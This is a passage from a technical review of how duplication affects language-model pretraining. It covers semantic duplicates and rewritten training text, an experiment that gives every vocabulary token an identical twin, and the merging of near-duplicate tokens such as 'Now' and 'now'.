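As n grows, it approaches but never exceeds K/ρ. Kazdan and colleagues do not give measured values of ρ, so the table uses invented ones, 0.05 for a weak model and 0.5 for a strong one, with 2 million distinct meanings. With exact copies, ρ is 1 for every model.

| Documents processed | Effective documents, weak model | Effective documents, strong model | Effective documents, exact copies |
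|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.0 million | 2.9 million | 1.7 million |
| 20 million | 13.3 million | 3.3 million | 1.8 million |
| 100 million | 28.6 million | 3.8 million | 2.0 million |
| Upper limit | 40 million | 4 million | 2 million |

The weak model treats most rewordings as new text, so it still gains from a longer run. The strong model has nearly reached its limit after 20 million documents. A developer who tested a corpus with small models would therefore overestimate how long a large model could keep improving on it.

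The formula is too pessimistic as a forecast of loss. According to its last column, no number of passes over 2 million documents is worth more than one pass over 2 million new ones. But in Chai and Xiong's experiments, a second epoch was worth nearly as much as fresh text. The formula averages gradients for a fixed model, whereas a real model changes after each step and learns only part of what it could from a document the first time.

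It also assumes that two texts either share a meaning completely or not at all. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing language models across languages, argues that even paraphrases carry different amounts of information, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities.

### Exact copies as a stand-in

The last part of the study tests what limited variety does to training. Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters, each on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They drew the documents at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents, and compared the results with runs that had almost no repeats. Small models did about as well on a small pool as the standard scaling law predicts, while larger models fell further and further behind. The relative increase in loss followed

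$$\Delta \approx a\,C^{\beta}\,K^{-\gamma}$$

where C is compute, K the number of unique documents and a, β and γ fitted constants. Since γ was close to 1, a pool one tenth the size gave about ten times the relative increase. Loss predicted from this formula was off by 0.77 per cent on average.

Developers do not know the number of distinct meanings, K, in a real corpus, so Kazdan and colleagues estimated it from the average similarity between nearest neighbours in the training text. With this estimate, the average error rose only to 0.90 per cent.

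All the repeats in these runs were exact copies. The models were too small to recognise semantic duplicates, and Kazdan and colleagues say they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. The experiment therefore belongs with the experiments on repeated documents and whole corpora. It also does not separate the effect of model size from that of the number of repeats. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest model trained on each document in the smallest pool about 7 times, and the largest about 69 times.

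The estimate of K has the same limitation, because an exact copy has a similarity of 1 and is easy to detect. For translations or paraphrases, a developer would first have to establish how similar semantic duplicates normally are. The harm from semantic duplicates is therefore inferred from two measured results, the rising similarity of gradients and the damage from exact copies, and the link between them is untested. Kazdan and colleagues suggest testing this by training large models on text with semantic duplicates removed.

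### Training on rewritten text

Generating rewordings would be pointless if they acted just like exact copies. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite passages from C4 in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They mixed the rewrites with the original text in equal parts and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models for about 300 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eight tests of general understanding and five of specialised knowledge.

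| Training text | Real tokens available | General tests | Specialised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 | 85 billion | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| All of C4 | 170 billion | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 320 billion | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| Half of C4 with rewrites | 85 billion | 49.4 | 45.5 |

A model trained with the rewrites did better than one trained on four times as much real text. Maini and colleagues estimate that the rewrites made training about three times faster. But the model trained with rewrites had slightly higher perplexity on held-out C4 text, so it was no better at predicting ordinary web pages.

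Rewriting also did better than simpler changes to the wording. In a smaller experiment, the team trained models with 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, which meant about ten passes over a pool of about 1.5 billion. Models trained on text with words replaced by synonyms or deleted at random had much higher perplexity on other kinds of text than models trained with rewrites mixed in, so the benefit of rewriting did not come only from breaking up exact repetition.

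Some of the gain over RefinedWeb came from the model that did the rewriting. Nearly a third of the gain on the general tests came from one test of common misconceptions, and Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model had corrected such errors. With 35 billion real tokens, question-and-answer rewrites gave a score of 45.0 on the specialised tests, compared with 40.8 for Wikipedia-style rewrites. Using both styles together did no better than using questions and answers alone, so a second rewording of the same pages added little.

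Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues separated these effects more carefully in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half from original pages in a high-quality part of FineWeb and half from rewritten pages from the same collection. The scores are averages over 12 tests and are low because the models are small and had little training.

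| Rewritten half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original FineWeb pages only) | 11.82 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

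The best ordinary web text, a corpus chosen for quality called DCLM, scored 13.77 without any rewriting. Plain paraphrase improved on the original text but scored below DCLM, while reorganising the content into problems, tables or questions scored well above DCLM. In repeated runs, chance moved the scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, less than most of these differences.

The gains were uneven. In a later comparison with DCLM, tables raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a common-sense test from 9.25 to 7.66. Part of the benefit probably comes from the rewritten text resembling the tests. Models trained only on rewritten text also did worse than those trained on a mixture, by about 2 points for tutorials.

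Rewriting could make even low-quality pages useful. Training on low-quality FineWeb pages alone gave a score of 8.83. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of the high-quality text with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise compares rewriting into good prose to aggressive filtering, which raises the quality of text already in the corpus.

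### How both findings can hold

The formula for effective documents assumes that every document is equally good. Rewriting changes a document's quality as well as its wording, so a model can learn more from a rewritten page than from a new page of worse text, even if the rewritten page means the same as its original. Tirumala and colleagues found much the same for selected pages that a model trained on twice.

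Under the formula, too, a rewording is more useful than another exact copy. Suppose a developer has 2 million documents and enough compute to train on 4 million. If each meaning occurs exactly twice, the denominator becomes 1 + ρ. Repeating every document gives the equivalent of 2 million documents, while adding one rewording of each gives 2.7 million for the strong model in the table and 3.8 million for the weak one. Adding 2 million new documents of equal quality would give the full 4 million.

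The formula predicts that the advantage of rewording shrinks as models become more capable, but rewriting experiments have not yet shown this. In 72 runs with four sizes of model, Niklaus and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7 to 5.2 points from adding rewritten text, far more than chance variation. But their largest model, with 6.2 billion parameters, trained on only about 3.4 tokens per parameter, and redundant text is unlikely to do much harm in a run that short.

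The variety of the rewrites may matter more as their number grows. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewrites by two models of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In samples of 10,000 mathematical problems from each, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word, while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Qwen 3 followed instructions more reliably, and in a smaller sample all of its problems had full solutions, compared with 68 per cent of SmolLM2's. But models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher on average, at 16.55 compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. SmolLM2's training on rewriting tasks may also have helped.

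Another approach adds new content as well as new wording. *WRAP++* (2026) combines pages that link to each other, so that the new text states relations found in neither page alone. It points out that earlier methods rewrite one document at a time. In the formula, combining pages should raise K rather than add more versions of the same meanings.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that developers now use rewriting widely. They also make translated copies on purpose. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of more than a trillion tokens made by translating the same documents into 36 languages. A model that already knows a document in English may learn few new facts from the Finnish version, but it still has Finnish words and grammar to learn.

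## Giving every token an identical twin

As with paraphrases and translations, we can ask whether a model connects different vocabulary entries for the same word, such as "now" and "Now". Ordinary text isn't a clean test of this because "Now" tends to start sentences and "now" tends to appear inside them. A model that treats them differently may have failed to connect them or may have learned a real difference in use. To rule out a real difference, Schäfer and colleagues gave every vocabulary entry a twin with exactly the same meaning.

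### The coin-flip experiment

They started with a vocabulary of about 16,000 entries and added a copy of each, for a total of about 32,000. They then went through the text and chose at random, with equal chances, which of the two entries would represent each token. "The cat sat on the mat" might become

the₁ cat₂ sat₂ on₁ the₂ mat₁

where the small numbers show which twin the coin flip picked. The next time the sentence occurs, it will probably have a different pattern. It has six tokens with two forms each, so there are 2^6 = 64 equally likely versions.

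A perfect learner would lose nothing. Each coin flip is independent of everything else in the text, so the forms of the earlier tokens carry no information about the next word. The probability of a text therefore splits into two factors per token:

$$p(w) = \prod_t p(c_t \mid c_{<t}) \times p(w_t \mid c_t)$$

Here c_t is the token in the ordinary vocabulary, c_{<t} is the tokens before it, and w_t is the form chosen by coin flip. The first factor is the usual next-token probability, and the second is always 1/2. A model that treated twins as interchangeable would predict the ordinary tokens as well as a model with one vocabulary entry per token. Any shortfall therefore measures how much worse a model predicts because it has to learn that the twins are equivalent.

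Most of the experiments used a small GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and 111 million parameters. Schäfer and colleagues trained it on 1.2 billion tokens of English books and tested it on 11 million held-out tokens. The model had at least 384 tokens of preceding context for every scored prediction.

The model with twins also has about 26 million more parameters, because it needs embeddings for twice as many entries. Schäfer and colleagues argue that this gives it no unfair advantage. Suppose that a model predicts the twin text perfectly. It must then give both twins the same probability, so replacing one twin's output embedding (the list of numbers used to predict a token) with the other's changes nothing. The same holds for the input embeddings, which represent tokens the model reads. To get a probability, the model multiplies each output embedding v with h, the list of numbers it has calculated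 from the context, takes the exponential and divides by the total over all entries. When the twins' embeddings are identical, their combined probability is

$$\frac{2\,e^{v_c \cdot h}}{2\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot h}} = \frac{e^{v_c \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot h}}$$

The right-hand side is the prediction of an ordinary model with 16,000 entries. The argument applies only to perfect models. If the extra parameters help a partly trained model, the experiment understates how much the twins hurt.

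### Projected perplexity

Comparing ordinary perplexities would be unfair, because the choice between twins adds one bit (0.69 nats) per token to the loss of even a perfect model. This doubles the perplexity, so a model with a perplexity of 21.9 on ordinary text would have 43.8 on twin text even if it predicted words equally well.

Projected perplexity, the measure that Schäfer and colleagues use instead, counts the twins' combined probability:

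$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\hat p(w_t) + \hat p(w'_t)}\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens, w_t is the form that occurred and w′_t is its twin. The table gives an invented example with four tokens.

| Token | Ordinary model | Twin model, form that occurred | Twin model, other form | Twin model, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
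| Second | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| **Perplexity** | 4.0 | 8.9 | | 4.3 |

The twin model's ordinary perplexity is more than twice that of the ordinary model, but its projected perplexity is only 8 per cent higher. Projected perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words by adding the probabilities of each pair of twins, so an uneven split between them does not affect it. On the first token, for example, the twin model favoured the wrong form, but only the total of 0.48 counts.

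### The cost in training data

The table compares the twin models with ordinary models that Schäfer and colleagues trained on all or part of the text.

| Vocabulary and training text | Perplexity, 111 million parameters | Perplexity, 370 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all of the text | 21.9 | 16.3 |
| Twins, all of the text | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, 85% of the text | 22.6 | 16.7 |
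| Ordinary, 50% of the text | 25.3 | not tested |

The twin model performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 85 per cent of the text, so its data efficiency is about 85 per cent. It needs 1/0.85 = 1.18 times as much text to reach the same perplexity as an ordinary model, which the paper's abstract gives as "roughly 17% more data". The paper's conclusion mistakenly describes the twin model as about 17 per cent less data efficient. The measured loss is 15 per cent, and a 17 per cent loss would mean needing 20 per cent more text.

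The measurement is not precise enough to separate these figures. The twin model's perplexity was slightly higher than that of the ordinary model trained on 85 per cent of the text, and interpolating towards the half-data run puts its efficiency at about 83 per cent. In related experiments, perplexity varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which near this point on the curve is equivalent to about 2 per cent of the data. The gap of 0.8 between the twin model and the ordinary model trained on all the text is several times larger, so the loss of efficiency is real, but its exact size is uncertain by a few percentage points.

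The last row of the table shows how much learning carries over between twins. With coin flips, each entry occurs half as often as it would in an ordinary vocabulary. A model that learned about each entry only from that entry's own occurrences might be expected to do about as well as one trained on half the text. The twin model did much better. If x is the value of one occurrence of a token's twin, relative to one occurrence of the token itself, then

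0.5 + 0.5x = 0.85,

which gives x = 0.7. On this rough reckoning, seeing "cat₂" teaches the model about 70 per cent as much about "cat₁" as seeing "cat₁" would. The half-data run is only an approximate picture of zero carry-over, because twins also multiply the versions of every context. A model with no carry-over at all would probably do worse than that run, and x would then be higher than 0.7.

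### More text, larger models and partial doubling

Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that the penalty shrinks with more training over the range they tested, although more training gives the model more time to connect the twins. They fitted one curve of perplexity against amount of text to the ordinary models and another to the twin models. For amounts up to about three times the standard 1.2 billion tokens, the twin models needed a nearly constant 1/0.85 (about 1.18) times as much text as the ordinary ones to reach the same perplexity.

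The result was the same for the model with 370 million parameters, which trained on 2.8 billion tokens. Twins raised its loss by 0.024, compared with 0.036 for the smaller model. But the larger model's loss fell more slowly with more text, so the smaller gap was still equivalent to about 15 per cent of the data.

In another series, they doubled only part of the vocabulary. Perplexity rose roughly in proportion to the share of entries doubled. Doubling 70 per cent of the entries gave a perplexity of about 22.4, equivalent to a 10 per cent loss of data efficiency. Doubling 70 of every 100 entries makes 170, of which 70, or 41 per cent, are redundant. That is about the share of near-duplicates in the vocabularies of several widely used models, so 10 per cent is an estimate of the most data efficiency those models could gain if their near-duplicates were as interchangeable as twins.

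### How learning carries over

The model connects the twins by learning similar embeddings for them. Two random lists of 768 numbers, such as embeddings at the start of training, have a cosine similarity close to 0. After training, the input embeddings of twins had an average similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity was higher for frequent tokens.

Nothing in the training program instructs the model to bring the twins together. The coin flips ensure that "cat₁" and "cat₂" appear in the same mixture of contexts, so over many occurrences the training adjustments push the two embeddings in the same direction. In a simple picture, each embedding is the sum of a shared part, which these pushes build up, and a private part left over from the random start. If the parts are at right angles and have lengths S and P, the similarity of the twins is

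$$\frac{S^2}{S^2 + P^2}$$

The similarity is 0.5 when the two parts are equally long, 0.8 when the shared part is twice as long as the private part, and 0.9 when it is three times as long. More occurrences make the shared part longer, so frequent tokens are better aligned. Real training is noisier because the adjustments also add differences between the twins.

Two further checks support this account. Schäfer and colleagues trained word2vec on the same text. Word2vec is an older, much simpler program that learns embeddings by predicting a word's neighbours. Its twins were even more closely aligned than the transformer's, so the effect does not depend on the transformer's design. They also used biased coins, which made one twin rarer than the other. Alignment was weaker with a more biased coin, apparently because the rarer twin occurred less often.

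Aligning the embeddings of twin tokens depends on mixing the twins within the same passages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) doubled the vocabulary in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* but wrote each sequence entirely in one copy, and the embeddings of matching tokens did not align.

Schäfer and colleagues then tested whether a skill learned with one twin also works with the other. They trained the twin model further on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used only the first twin of every pair in this training and kept the model's embeddings fixed. The model averaged 71 per cent accuracy both on test questions written with the first twins and on those written with the second twins. The ordinary model scored 72 per cent.

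The later layers of the model evidently process both twins in much the same way. But the test is fairly lenient, because a model can often classify a sentence correctly without processing every word accurately, and an average over several tasks could hide a small loss. Keeping the embeddings fixed also preserved the existing alignment. If they had been free to change, further training would have moved the first twins but not the second ones, and carry-over might have been weaker.

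### Rare tokens and output embeddings

Carry-over between twins is weakest for rare tokens. A vocabulary entry that makes up one in a million tokens occurs about 1,200 times in the training text, so each twin occurs about 600 times and their embeddings have less time to converge.

To see where the drop in performance comes from, Schäfer and colleagues trained a model with twins for only half of the vocabulary. They then measured how much worse it predicted each token than the ordinary model did.

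| Tokens predicted | Average increase in loss |
|---|---|
| All | 0.015 |
| Tokens with twins | 0.018 |
| Tokens without twins | 0.012 |

The model predicted tokens with twins worst, especially the rare ones, probably because each of their output embeddings gets only half as many updates. When "mat₁" is the next token, training adjusts the output embeddings to make "mat₁" more probable and every other token less probable, including "mat₂", which would have been an equally good answer. Land and Meister (2026) point out in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that in real vocabularies, too, the rarer form of a common word can get as few updates as a rare string.

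An n-gram model, which is much simpler, would not have this problem. It predicts the next word by counting which words followed the last few words in its training text. Suppose "on the" occurs 100 times and "mat" follows it 40 times. If only "mat" has a twin, the counts might be 23 for "mat₁" and 17 for "mat₂", but they still add up to 40 in 100, so the projected prediction is the same as before, however unevenly the coin flips fell. A neural network gradually fits its output embeddings instead of counting, so two half-trained embeddings do not automatically add up to one fully trained embedding.

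### Twins in the context

Tokens without twins were also harder to predict, even though their output embeddings got the usual number of updates. Their loss rose by 0.012, two thirds of the rise for tokens with twins. So most of the increase in loss in this experiment probably came from something that affects all predictions, such as twins among the earlier tokens.

Schäfer and colleagues looked for this by comparing predictions from contexts with many twins and contexts with few. They found no clear trend over the full window of 512 tokens, but predictions were clearly worse when there were more twins within the nearest 16 tokens. A model relies heavily on the last few words to predict the next one, so small errors in how it represents them matter more than errors far back in the text.

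The private part of each embedding is a likely source of such errors. It carries no information, but the later layers receive it along with the shared part. In the simple picture above, a similarity of 0.8 means the private part makes up a fifth of the embedding's squared length. Each pair of twins also differs in its own way, so no single correction in the later layers could remove the difference for every pair.

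Here the comparison with an n-gram model is reversed. If the context words have twins, "on the" becomes four separate contexts with about 25 occurrences each. A context of ten words has 1,024 versions, and most of them would never occur in the training text. The n-gram model treats these versions as unrelated. The transformer largely avoids the problem because twins have similar embeddings, which lead to similar predictions.

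This division between inputs and outputs is approximate, because Schäfer and colleagues duplicated both at once. They note that a clean separation would require models with twins only in the input or only in the output. Poorly trained output embeddings could also affect tokens without twins, because probabilities must add up to 1, so too much probability for one token leaves less for the others.

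### Why a second correct answer is costly

Adding possible answers does not by itself seem to make prediction harder. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) reports a test on a tiny model that reads and predicts single bytes. The number of possible outputs was raised from 256 to 4,096 by adding ones that were never correct, with everything else unchanged. Loss was 2.259 with 256 outputs and 2.264 with 4,096, a difference well within chance variation. Unlike these added outputs, a twin is the correct answer half of the time. Twins therefore probably make prediction harder by dividing the evidence between two right answers.

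Theory gives some reasons why several right answers are harder to learn than one. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed the last layer of a language model in a simplified case where k different tokens are equally likely to come next. They found that:

- the number of contexts whose predictions the layer can store is proportional to the size of the vocabulary divided by k;
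- the embeddings need at least 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k answers exactly;
- early in training, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers grows at a rate proportional to 1/k.

Training also shows the model only one of the k correct tokens at a time, and this sampling leaves a lasting error of about (k − 1)/(4k) in their model. The error is zero for one correct token and 1/8 for two.

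Twins double both k and the vocabulary size, so the theory predicts no change in the number of contexts the layer can store. Applied directly, it also predicts that the minimum embedding length would double and that the model would make half as much progress early in training. But the paper did not test twins, and it assumes that the sets of right answers are random, whereas twins always belong to the same sets. A model that gives twins identical output embeddings can treat them as one answer, so it does not need longer embeddings. Projected perplexity also ignores errors in how the model divides probability between twins, which removes part of the sampling error.

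That leaves the period before the output embeddings align, when the model has to learn two answers separately. This would affect rare tokens most, as Schäfer and colleagues found, but it would not explain why the loss in data efficiency stayed at about 15 per cent when they trained on more text.

### Twins and memorisation

*How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes, 2021) had earlier used the same coin-flip method to study memorisation. It found that models with larger vocabularies memorised their training data more easily. One test gave each of 367,388 sentence pairs one of two labels at random, so a model could do better than chance on the training data only by memorising individual pairs.

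The researchers trained a small four-layer language model for up to 500 epochs. With a vocabulary of 611 entries, it reproduced about 94 per cent of the labels, and with the largest vocabularies, practically all of them. Larger vocabularies also made it easier to tell which examples a model had trained on and to recover answers from its training data. These trends remained when the researchers kept the number of parameters roughly constant.

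A larger BPE vocabulary has more distinct tokens and splits the same text into fewer pieces. To separate these effects, Kharitonov and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary without reducing the number of tokens in the text. They started from the smallest vocabulary and replaced each occurrence of a token with one of two new tokens, chosen at random, so that "cat" became "cat1" or "cat2".

Accuracy on the random labels fell sharply at first and rose only as the vocabulary grew much larger, whereas it rose steadily with the BPE vocabularies. If the number of distinct tokens were what mattered, memorisation should have become easier straight away. The researchers also ruled out a third explanation, that BPE helps by removing redundancy from the text, because the effect appeared again in random strings, which have no redundancy. They concluded that shorter sequences were the main cause.

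That conclusion rests on ruling out the alternatives rather than on a direct test of sequence length. The twin experiment is also an imperfect test of vocabulary size, because its coin flips add random variation that a larger BPE vocabulary does not have. It gives clearer evidence about twins themselves. The initial fall is consistent with twins dividing the evidence about a word. The later rise occurs because, when a token has very many forms, some of them appear in only one training example, and the model can link such a form directly to that example's label.

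This second effect occurs only if the training data keeps the same forms in every epoch, as it would if "cat2" were written into the text once. Schäfer and colleagues' model saw its text only once, so it could not have learned to use the pattern of coin flips to identify a passage. A developer could flip the coins again in each epoch. This would resemble BPE-dropout, which makes repeated passages harder to memorise, but it is unknown whether twins would have the same benefit.

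### Later tests and current models

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to repeat the coin-flip design on a language model of current size. The closest later test, *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, 2026), is smaller than the original. Regneri and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on recipes and on simple children's stories. They invented up to 50 new words, each of which replaced half the occurrences of two existing words. For example, "structalade" replaced half the instances of "structure" and half the instances of "marmalade".

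The models' overall accuracy did not change significantly, which is unsurprising with so few altered words. When the two existing words had unrelated meanings, accuracy was lower on batches of text that contained the invented word or the words it competed with. This fits the finding that competing forms make the surrounding text harder to predict, but it is weak evidence about twins. "Structalade" has two meanings, itself a difficulty, and the tokeniser splits it into existing pieces instead of giving it a new entry. Regneri and colleagues also compared batches of different text, which may not have been equally hard to predict.

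The harm that twins would do to a current model therefore has to be extrapolated. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 12,500 times as many as Schäfer and colleagues' small model. An entry that makes up one in a million tokens would occur 15 million times in that run, so each twin would occur 7.5 million times, compared with 600 in the small model. Since alignment improves with the number of occurrences, the embeddings of all but the rarest twins should become very similar.

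The penalty might not vanish at larger scale. The ratio of 1/0.85 showed no sign of falling when the amount of text tripled, although that is a tiny step towards trillions of tokens. The loss curve also flattens with scale, so even a very small increase in loss could be equivalent to losing a substantial share of the data. Current vocabularies are also larger, with 100,000 entries for GPT-4 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 7B, so they contain more rare entries.

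## Merging near-duplicate tokens in real vocabularies

Twin tokens mean the same thing by construction, whereas near-duplicates such as "Now" and "now" are only nearly interchangeable. Schäfer and colleagues found that merging the vocabulary entries of near-duplicates made their models worse, although merging should help if models waste training text by learning each form separately. Other methods therefore try to let a model apply what it learns about one form to the other while still distinguishing them.

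### How many entries are near-duplicates

Schäfer and colleagues measured how much a vocabulary shrinks after merging entries that differ only in a space, a capital or a plural ending. The reduction is 46 per cent for Claude 2.1, 43 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 39 for Gemma 7B, 37 for Mistral 7B and 35 for Llama 1 and 2. For GPT-4, merging across spaces alone removes 19 per cent of entries, across capitals 24 and across plurals 9. These add up to more than 43 because the rules overlap. Of "book", "Book", "books" and "Books", the capitals rule and the plural rule each remove two entries, but together they remove only three.

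Later counts use different rules. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) examined the GPT-4 vocabulary, which Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 build on. It has about 24,600 entries that are whole English words with a leading space. Ignoring capitals leaves 17,700. Also reducing each word to its base form ("walked" and "walker" to "walk") leaves 14,300, which is 42 per cent below the original count.

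Common words have the most forms. Land and Meister took the 10,000 most frequent English words and found that GPT-4's vocabulary stores 3,784 of them as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each. For 771 words, it has all six forms: lower case, title case and upper case, each with and without a leading space. They also trained new tokenisers on web text in six languages, each with about 35,000 entries. With the BPE method, between 19 per cent (Russian) and 39 per cent (Korean) of entries differed from another entry only by a space. Merging would remove half of these entries, since the percentages count both members of each pair.

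Merging entries does not remove all duplication, because some words have an entry only with a leading space or only without one. In GPT-4's vocabulary, 5,178 words are a single token in one of these forms but split into several tokens in the other. For example, "together" is one token after a space but can otherwise become "to" and "gether".

### A limit of about 10 per cent

The twin experiment implied that, at the duplicate rates of real vocabularies, perfect sharing between near-duplicates would reduce the training text needed by at most about 10 per cent. This limit assumes that duplicates come in pairs, but common words often have four or more forms. It also leaves out any gain from giving the freed entries to other words. A bigger problem is that real near-duplicates are not as interchangeable as the twins in the experiment.

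### Merging made the models worse

To test that assumption, Schäfer and colleagues merged entries in their ordinary vocabulary and trained the same small model on the same text. The first rule ignored spaces at the start or end of an entry, the second ignored capitalization, and the third dropped a final "s" from entries of at least four letters. A fourth version applied all three. The table gives projected perplexity, which is calculated after adding up the probabilities of all forms that a rule treats as one, so the unmerged model's score varies from column to column.

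| Model | Spaces | Capitals | Plurals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries removed | 10% | 12% | 8% | 29% |
| Unmerged | 21.80 | 21.50 | 21.56 | 20.99 |
| Unmerged, 90% of the text | 22.21 | 21.91 | 21.97 | 21.76 |
| Merged | 22.14 | 21.87 | 21.82 | 22.08 |
| Merged, with a marker | 21.92 | 21.45 | 21.59 | 21.15 |

Merging removed 29 per cent of the vocabulary's entries, which reverses the equivalent of duplicating about 40 per cent of the entries in a clean vocabulary. If the merged forms had been true duplicates, perplexity should have fallen by about 0.2, but it rose by 1.09.

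The paper estimates that merging does as much harm as removing 5 to 10 per cent of the training text. That fits the three separate rules, which are equivalent to removing about 6 to 9 per cent. The estimate is too low for the combined rule, which gives a perplexity of 22.08, well above that of an unmerged model trained on 90 per cent of the text.

### What a capital letter reveals about the next word

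Even a perfect model would do worse after merging, because the merged text contains less information. Suppose that "Apple" and "apple" are equally common, and that the next word is always "announced" or "pie". "Announced" follows "Apple" 90% of the time and "apple" 10% of the time. A model that distinguishes the two tokens can reach an average loss of 0.33 on the next word. After merging, "announced" and "pie" are equally likely to follow "apple", so the lowest possible average loss is 0.69.

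The difference, 0.37, is the mutual information between the capital and the next word, given everything else the model sees. In general, merging raises the lowest achievable loss by the amount of information that the discarded details of earlier tokens carry about the next merged token. This amount is zero for twins, but for real near-duplicates it is positive whenever the form helps predict what follows.

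Tokens with nearly the same form may or may not have similar meanings. Schäfer and colleagues took 100 random pairs that differ only by a space and compared the first use of each token in the training text. In 53 pairs the meanings were very similar, as with "writing" on its own and in "handwriting". About half of the remaining pairs clearly differed in meaning, as with "he" on its own and in "breathe". The others were fragments too short to judge, such as "sche" in "schemed" and in "Nietzsche".

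The embeddings of the natural near-duplicates had an average similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.8 for twins. Real differences in meaning could explain this gap, but so could frequency, because natural forms often differ greatly in frequency and twins were also less aligned when a biased coin made one of them rare.

Merging also made the merged words harder to predict. When Schäfer and colleagues merged only half of the pairs that differ by a space, loss rose by 0.014 on the merged tokens and by 0.010 on the unmerged near-duplicates. For pairs that differ by capitalization or a plural ending, the gap between the two groups was only 0.001. The merged tokens probably did worse because a single output embedding has to suit the contexts of both forms.

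### Restoring the distinction with a marker

The measured rise in perplexity is a net effect, since pooled evidence may have helped while lost information hurt. To separate the two, Schäfer and colleagues kept the merged entries but marked the variant forms in the input. Whenever the original token was a variant, they added a learned list of numbers, called a marker embedding, to the input. The input for "Now" was therefore the embedding of "now" plus the marker for capitals. The version with all three rules had three markers.

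The marker removed most of the damage from merging. With a single rule, the merged model was statistically indistinguishable from the unmerged one. These comparisons could hardly have detected a benefit, though, because the expected gain from merging about 10 per cent of the vocabulary entries is smaller than the chance variation between runs. The combined rule is a better test because its expected gain was about 0.2, but merging still raised perplexity by 0.16, a statistically significant difference.

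The marker lets the model tell the forms apart, so information lost from the context no longer explains the shortfall. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that one marker cannot capture differences that vary from word to word. The capital in "Now" usually means only that a sentence has begun, while the capital in "Apple" changes what the word refers to. The merged model also still has only one output embedding for both forms.

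Projected perplexity doesn't measure how well a model chooses between "Now" and "now", which it has to do when it writes text, so the comparison favors merging in this respect.

### Codes for spaces and capitals

A tokeniser can instead write the distinction into the text as a separate token. Land and Meister put a boundary marker at each end of every word and delete the space between two marked words. With a dot as the marker, "the cat" becomes ·the··cat·, and the decoder turns each pair of adjacent dots back into a space. A "the" that follows a quotation mark also becomes ·the·, so it uses the same entry as a "the" that follows a space. Two more codes mark the word after them as title case or upper case, so that "Ash" and "ASH" can share the entry for "ash".

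No information is lost, and the model has to predict the codes like any other token, so this comparison includes the bits needed to predict them, which projected perplexity leaves out. Land and Meister trained a model with 298 million parameters three times on each version. The table gives the loss for BPE vocabularies in bits per byte of the original text, followed by changes from that loss.

| Vocabulary | English | Russian | Korean |
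|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8853 | 0.5503 | 0.8543 |
| Markers on words | −0.0085 | −0.0071 | +0.0003 |
| Markers on words, punctuation and numbers | −0.0053 | −0.0068 | +0.0003 |
| The same, with codes for capitals | −0.0060 | −0.0081 | +0.0003 |

The loss in English and Russian fell by about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, and each improvement was statistically significant. A second method of building the vocabulary gave the same pattern. This is the best evidence so far that a vocabulary without spacing duplicates can lead to a better model.

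Land and Meister say they could not fully separate the effect of removing duplicates from the benefit of telling the model where words begin and end, so their result does not show that removing duplicates caused the improvement. The Korean result adds to the doubt. Korean had the largest share of spacing duplicates, so it should have gained the most if pooling the evidence were the main benefit. The markers removed all of those duplicates, yet the loss did not improve. They leave open why Korean differed.

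The codes for capitals were an even weaker test of sharing, because they left most of the duplication in place. In English, the proportion of entries that differed from another only in capitals fell from 35.8 to 33.6 per cent. The vocabulary-building program could merge a code with the word after it, so frequent words such as "The" regained their own entries.

The markers also freed few entries for other uses. Land and Meister built a shared vocabulary of 64,000 learned entries from text that was 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Korean. With markers and codes, about 1,000 entries moved from the Latin alphabet to Korean script, but the average Korean token covered 1.6 per cent less text than before.

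Similar ideas are much older. Land and Meister cite a 2019 translation system by Patrick Wilken and Evgeny Matusov that predicted a lower-case piece of a word and its capitalisation as separate factors. They report that modern language models have adopted few such methods.

### Composing words from a base form

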